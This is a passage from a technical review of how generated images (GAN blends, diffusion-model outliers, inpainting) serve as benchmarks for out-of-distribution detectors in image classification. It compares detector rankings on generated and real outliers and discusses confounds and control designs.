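Another problem is the images, which Mukhoti and colleagues describe as containing patches of the original class in an odd order, making the object unrecognisable. They argue that an outlier need not look like a real object, as long as it resembles the inliers visually and differs in meaning. But a detector could flag a scrambled spider because its legs are in the wrong place and still be unable to tell a black widow from a tarantula. Another might recognise a black widow by its markings but accept the scrambled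 spider because all its parts are familiar.

To check meaning, they ran a second ensemble on generated CIFAR-10 outliers, and it mostly failed to predict the original class. This shows that the original class is hard to recognise, but not that the images depict something else. The second ensemble also had the same six architectures as the one used in training, so both may make the same mistakes. To check appearance, they computed the FID to CIFAR-10's training images. It was slightly lower for the generated outliers than for CIFAR-100, which supports the claim that the outliers look similar to CIFAR-10 images. They report no human labels.

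The inliers in these tests are photographs, while the outliers come from a GAN. The same mismatch distorted scores in BROAD. Using ordinary BigGAN images as test inliers would make the comparison cleaner.

### Sampling from the edges of a GAN

A simpler approach changes only the generator's random input. In *On Outlier Exposure with Generative Models*, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2022) sample outliers from low-density regions of a trained generator and use them for outlier exposure, which means training a classifier on example outliers. In their experiments, these outliers tended to make classifiers more robust than uniform noise did.

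Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, apply the idea to BigGAN by drawing the noise vector with a variance of 2 instead of 1, the opposite of truncation. A noise vector with 128 entries normally has a length of about 11.3, give or take 0.7. At a variance of 2, the typical length is 16, which the generator almost never receives in training. The pytorch-ood library distributes 50,000 such images from a BigGAN trained on CIFAR-100. According to its *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.goe*, the default is σ = 50 and the alternative is 2. Botschen and colleagues write the parameter as σ², so it is unclear whether these numbers are variances or standard deviations, but 50 is extreme in either case.

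These images would have a labelling problem as a test set, because the class vector is an ordinary one and an image requested as an orchid may still show an orchid, only badly drawn. Botschen and colleagues note that raising the variance makes the images less realistic, but that gives no reason to expect a new kind of object. The method would serve better as a control for the blends, like the elephants with a weakened class signal proposed earlier.

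The images do help in training, but that does not make them suitable for tests. Botschen and colleagues tested a CIFAR-100 classifier on eight outlier sets, using a score called energy that combines all the class outputs. Training on about 10,000 generated outliers raised the average AUROC from 0.818 to 0.844. Adding random noise to those outliers raised it to 0.911, and changes designed to mislead the classifier raised it to 0.937. Neither change made the outliers more like real objects.

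### Outliers from text-to-image models

Text-to-image diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for generating training outliers. Dream-OOD, the method of *Dream the Impossible*, picks points away from the known classes in the text embedding space, and Stable Diffusion generates images from them. *FodFoM* (2024) alters the text embedding of a known class to generate images that resemble the class but differ from it. It also makes background images by locating and blurring the object in a photograph.

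An altered text representation, like a blended class vector, has no name, so nobody can say in advance what the resulting image should show. People would have to label such images before they could be used to test detectors. The background images would be more useful in a test, because a detector that accepts them is relying on the surroundings. A control set would need the same kind of blurred patches, since blur alone could cause a detector to reject an image.

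An ordinary prompt avoids the naming problem. It can specify a particular background and an object that is absent from ImageNet, and therefore from BigGAN's training data. However, the generated images differ more in style from the inliers, because text-to-image models learned from huge collections of web images, whereas BigGAN learned from the same photographs that supply the inliers. *RODEO* (2025) shows generated outliers that look very different from the inliers, and suggests that this kind of training data may be the cause.

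A suitable control would consist of images of familiar classes from the same generator. *GenSyn10* (2026) offers something close to this, with images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from three recent open text-to-image models. It records the prompt and random seed for each image and reserves a fourth model for further tests. If a detector fitted to CIFAR-10 photographs flags these images as often as generated images of new objects, it is detecting the generator. The control is imperfect because the images cover only part of the variety in CIFAR-10, scoring 0.263 out of 1 on a measure of that coverage.

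### Style reverses its effect

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence on whether real and generated outliers give the same results. It treats novelty as a matter of degree. Long and colleagues use CLIP, a pair of networks that place images and captions in a shared space. A learned rotation of this space puts an image's content in one half of its coordinates and its style in the other. They then measure the novelty of an image's content and style separately, by its distance to the nearest ImageNet photographs, and divide each measure into eight levels.

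The separation of content from style is good but incomplete. CLIP labelled 67.5% of ImageNet images correctly using only the content half, compared with 70.1% using the full space. Using only the style half, it still labelled 7.3% correctly, whereas guessing would give 0.1%.

They sorted 11.6 million photographs from the larger ImageNet-21K collection into the resulting 64 combinations. Some combinations were almost empty, because unusual content and unusual style tend to occur together in photographs. A second set, Syn-IS, avoids this problem because its images are generated. They combined ImageNet-21K labels with 51 style descriptions, such as watercolour and papercut, and used the text-to-image model SDXL-Turbo to generate 5,000 images for every combination of levels.

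The next table shows how much each detector's AUROC changes, in hundredths, when content or style moves one level further from ImageNet. All detectors used the same ResNet-50. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images in the network's feature space. ODIN, DICE, ASH and RankFeat modify the input, weights or features before computing a score.

| Detector | Content, photographs | Content, generated | Style, photographs | Style, generated |
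|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | +5.6 | +2.3 | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| ODIN | +5.3 | +2.7 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.5 | +2.7 | −2.0 | +2.9 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | +2.9 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| KNN | +6.6 | +3.3 | −2.2 | +1.7 |
| DICE | +4.5 | +3.0 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| RankFeat | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| ASH | +5.6 | +3.5 | −1.7 | +0.8 |

All eight detectors respond to content in both sets, so generated outliers carry semantic information that detectors can use. But the effect of style changes sign between the two sets for six of the eight detectors. From the lowest to the highest style level, the Mahalanobis distance loses about 0.14 on photographs and gains about 0.20 on generated images. The ranking of detectors by sensitivity to content also changes. Maximum softmax comes second on photographs and seventh on generated images, and the rank correlation between the two sets is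 only about 0.46.

Long and colleagues give two explanations for the reversal. Syn-IS contains much stranger styles than ImageNet-21K, so detectors may flag a papercut, for example, because of its style. In that case the reversal reflects a real difference between the sets rather than artefacts. They also suspect that detectors recognise patterns left by the generator, because most detectors did better on generated images than on photographs when the content was close to ImageNet. The experiment had no generated inliers, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

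The levels in Syn-IS are also less reliable than those for photographs, because Long and colleagues measured the prompts and not the finished images. If SDXL-Turbo left part of a prompt out of an image, that image got the wrong level.

### Objects with a part in the wrong place

In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a controlled test. They wanted outliers made entirely of familiar parts, such as a cup whose handle is on the inside. They prompted the diffusion model FLUX.2 for a surreal design prototype of a known object with one component in an impossible position. They generated the inliers from matching prompts and the same random seeds, and inspected the images by hand. Inliers and outliers therefore come from one generator, as in the BigGAN benchmarks, but here the intended difference is easy to describe.

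The CoOD paper also includes a test made from real photographs by regrouping ImageNet classes that have similar components in different arrangements. The table gives AUROCs for four detectors, including the paper's own, CoOD, which compares an image's parts and their positions with those of the known classes. The ranks cover the 13 earlier detectors with a reported AUROC on both sets.

| Detector | Generated | Rank | Real photographs | Rank |
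|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 0.763 | 1 | 0.556 | 12 |
| MaxLogit | 0.596 | 2 | 0.683 | 8 |
| Dual | 0.575 | 6 | 0.700 | 1 |
| CoOD | 0.942 | not ranked | 0.754 | not ranked |

Across those 13 detectors, the rank correlation between the generated images and the photographs is about −0.15, so the generated set is almost no help in choosing a detector for the photographs. Some of the reordering may be chance, since nine of the detectors score between 0.68 and 0.70 on the photographs. But ViM's fall from first on the generated images to twelfth on the photographs is too large to explain this way.

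However, the two sets contain different kinds of outlier. An impossible cup is stranger than a real object from a neighbouring class, and a detector could plausibly be good at finding only the impossible objects. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* that the choice of outliers affected results more than the choice of detector. To isolate the effect of using generated images, Liu and colleagues would need either photographs of objects with misplaced parts, which are hard to find, or generated images of the regrouped ImageNet classes, which would be easy to make.

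Images generated from the same seed start from the same random noise, but changing the prompt can affect the whole image, just as changing the class vector does in BigGAN. For example, a prompt that moves a cup's handle may also change the lighting or the shape of the cup.

### Replacing the object and keeping the photograph

Inpainting gives more control over the background because a diffusion model redraws only a marked region of a photograph, following a prompt, and fits the new content to its surroundings. *Dream-Box* (2025) uses inpainting to put unfamiliar objects into the boxes annotators drew around familiar ones. *Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?* (2024) does the same and finds that keeping the original scene matters. Images of new objects generated entirely from scratch looked good but were of little use for training its detector.

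Both methods produce training data, but their design suits a test better than blending does. Inpainting keeps the background of the original photograph, while the background of a blend depends on how BigGAN combines the two classes. The box also limits the size of the new object, so an elephant would not automatically fill more of the frame than a magpie.

Recent work on related tasks has found several ways in which such edits go wrong, along with some remedies:

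- **Changes outside the marked region.** *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) tests the explanations of vision-language models with edited images. It outlines the intended region automatically and accepts an edit only if colours and structure change enough inside the outline and very little outside it. Even small changes can matter, since *Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?* found that minor edits to the background noticeably altered how a detector represented an untouched object.
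- **Traces of processing.** Some editors pass the whole photograph through an autoencoder, which slightly changes every pixel. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) therefore includes controls that match the processing, so that a forgery detector has to find the replaced background. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) has the image model that makes its edited pictures redraw the unedited ones as well.
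- **Failed edits.** In the same work, about half of 158 attempts to reverse the direction of an object failed, as did at least a third of 302 attempts to change a number of objects.
- **Wrong labels.** *SafetyPairs* (2025) makes small edits that turn an unsafe image into a safe one. A vision-language model first answers yes-or-no questions about the result, and people then check the images that pass. Edits in the opposite direction looked less realistic, so the direction of an edit can itself become a confound.

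*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) uses GradNorm, an outlier detector, to measure how far its edited images have drifted from the originals. This check is reasonable for testing segmentation, but it would be a mistake in a benchmark for outlier detectors, because discarding images with high GradNorm scores would remove the outliers that GradNorm finds.

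A test for new objects could combine these remedies by editing both the inlier and the outlier. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the editor would replace the dog with another familiar animal to make the inlier, and with an unfamiliar one to make the outlier. Both images would have the same lawn, marked region and traces of editing. If each edit had an independent 50% chance of failing, only a quarter of the pairs would survive, so yielding 5,000 would require attempting about 20,000. The surviving pairs would over-represent objects that the editor draws well. A rare beetle might still look less convincing than a cat, which would leave a differential artefact.

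### The options side by side

The table compares these designs as tests of whether a detector recognises new objects. Low-likelihood sampling was built for training, and paired inpainting is the proposal just described. The last row is ImageNet-X, a split of ImageNet's classes that *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* builds from 558 parent categories.

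| Design | Held fixed | Varied | Who checks the labels | Known confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN blends | Generator, cropping, resizing | Class vector | The designers, from samples | Artefacts of blending, complexity, unclear content |
| GAN trained for disagreement | General appearance, roughly | Disagreement between classifiers | Classifiers | Only outliers generated, scrambled objects |
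| Low-likelihood GAN samples | Generator, ordinary class vectors | Size of the noise vector | Nobody | Badly drawn images of familiar classes |
| Syn-IS | Number of images at each level | Prompted content and style | CLIP, from the prompts | Only outliers generated, ignored prompts |
| Misplaced components | Generator, seed, most of the prompt | Position of one part | The designers, by hand | Side effects on the rest of the image |
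| Paired inpainting | Photograph, marked region, editor | Object in the region | A model, then people | Uneven quality of the new objects |
| ImageNet-X | Photograph collection | Class | ImageNet's annotators | Backgrounds, framing, labelling errors |

Paired inpainting comes closest to the control that Wang and colleagues wanted, but its rankings would still need checking against photographs. ImageNet-X suits this check because it involves no generator. A researcher could generate images of the classes on both sides of its split and rank the same detectors on the photographs and on the generated images. The classes would be the same in both tests, so a change in the ranking would have to come from the images. Neither Syn-IS nor the misplaced components can establish that the images caused such a change.
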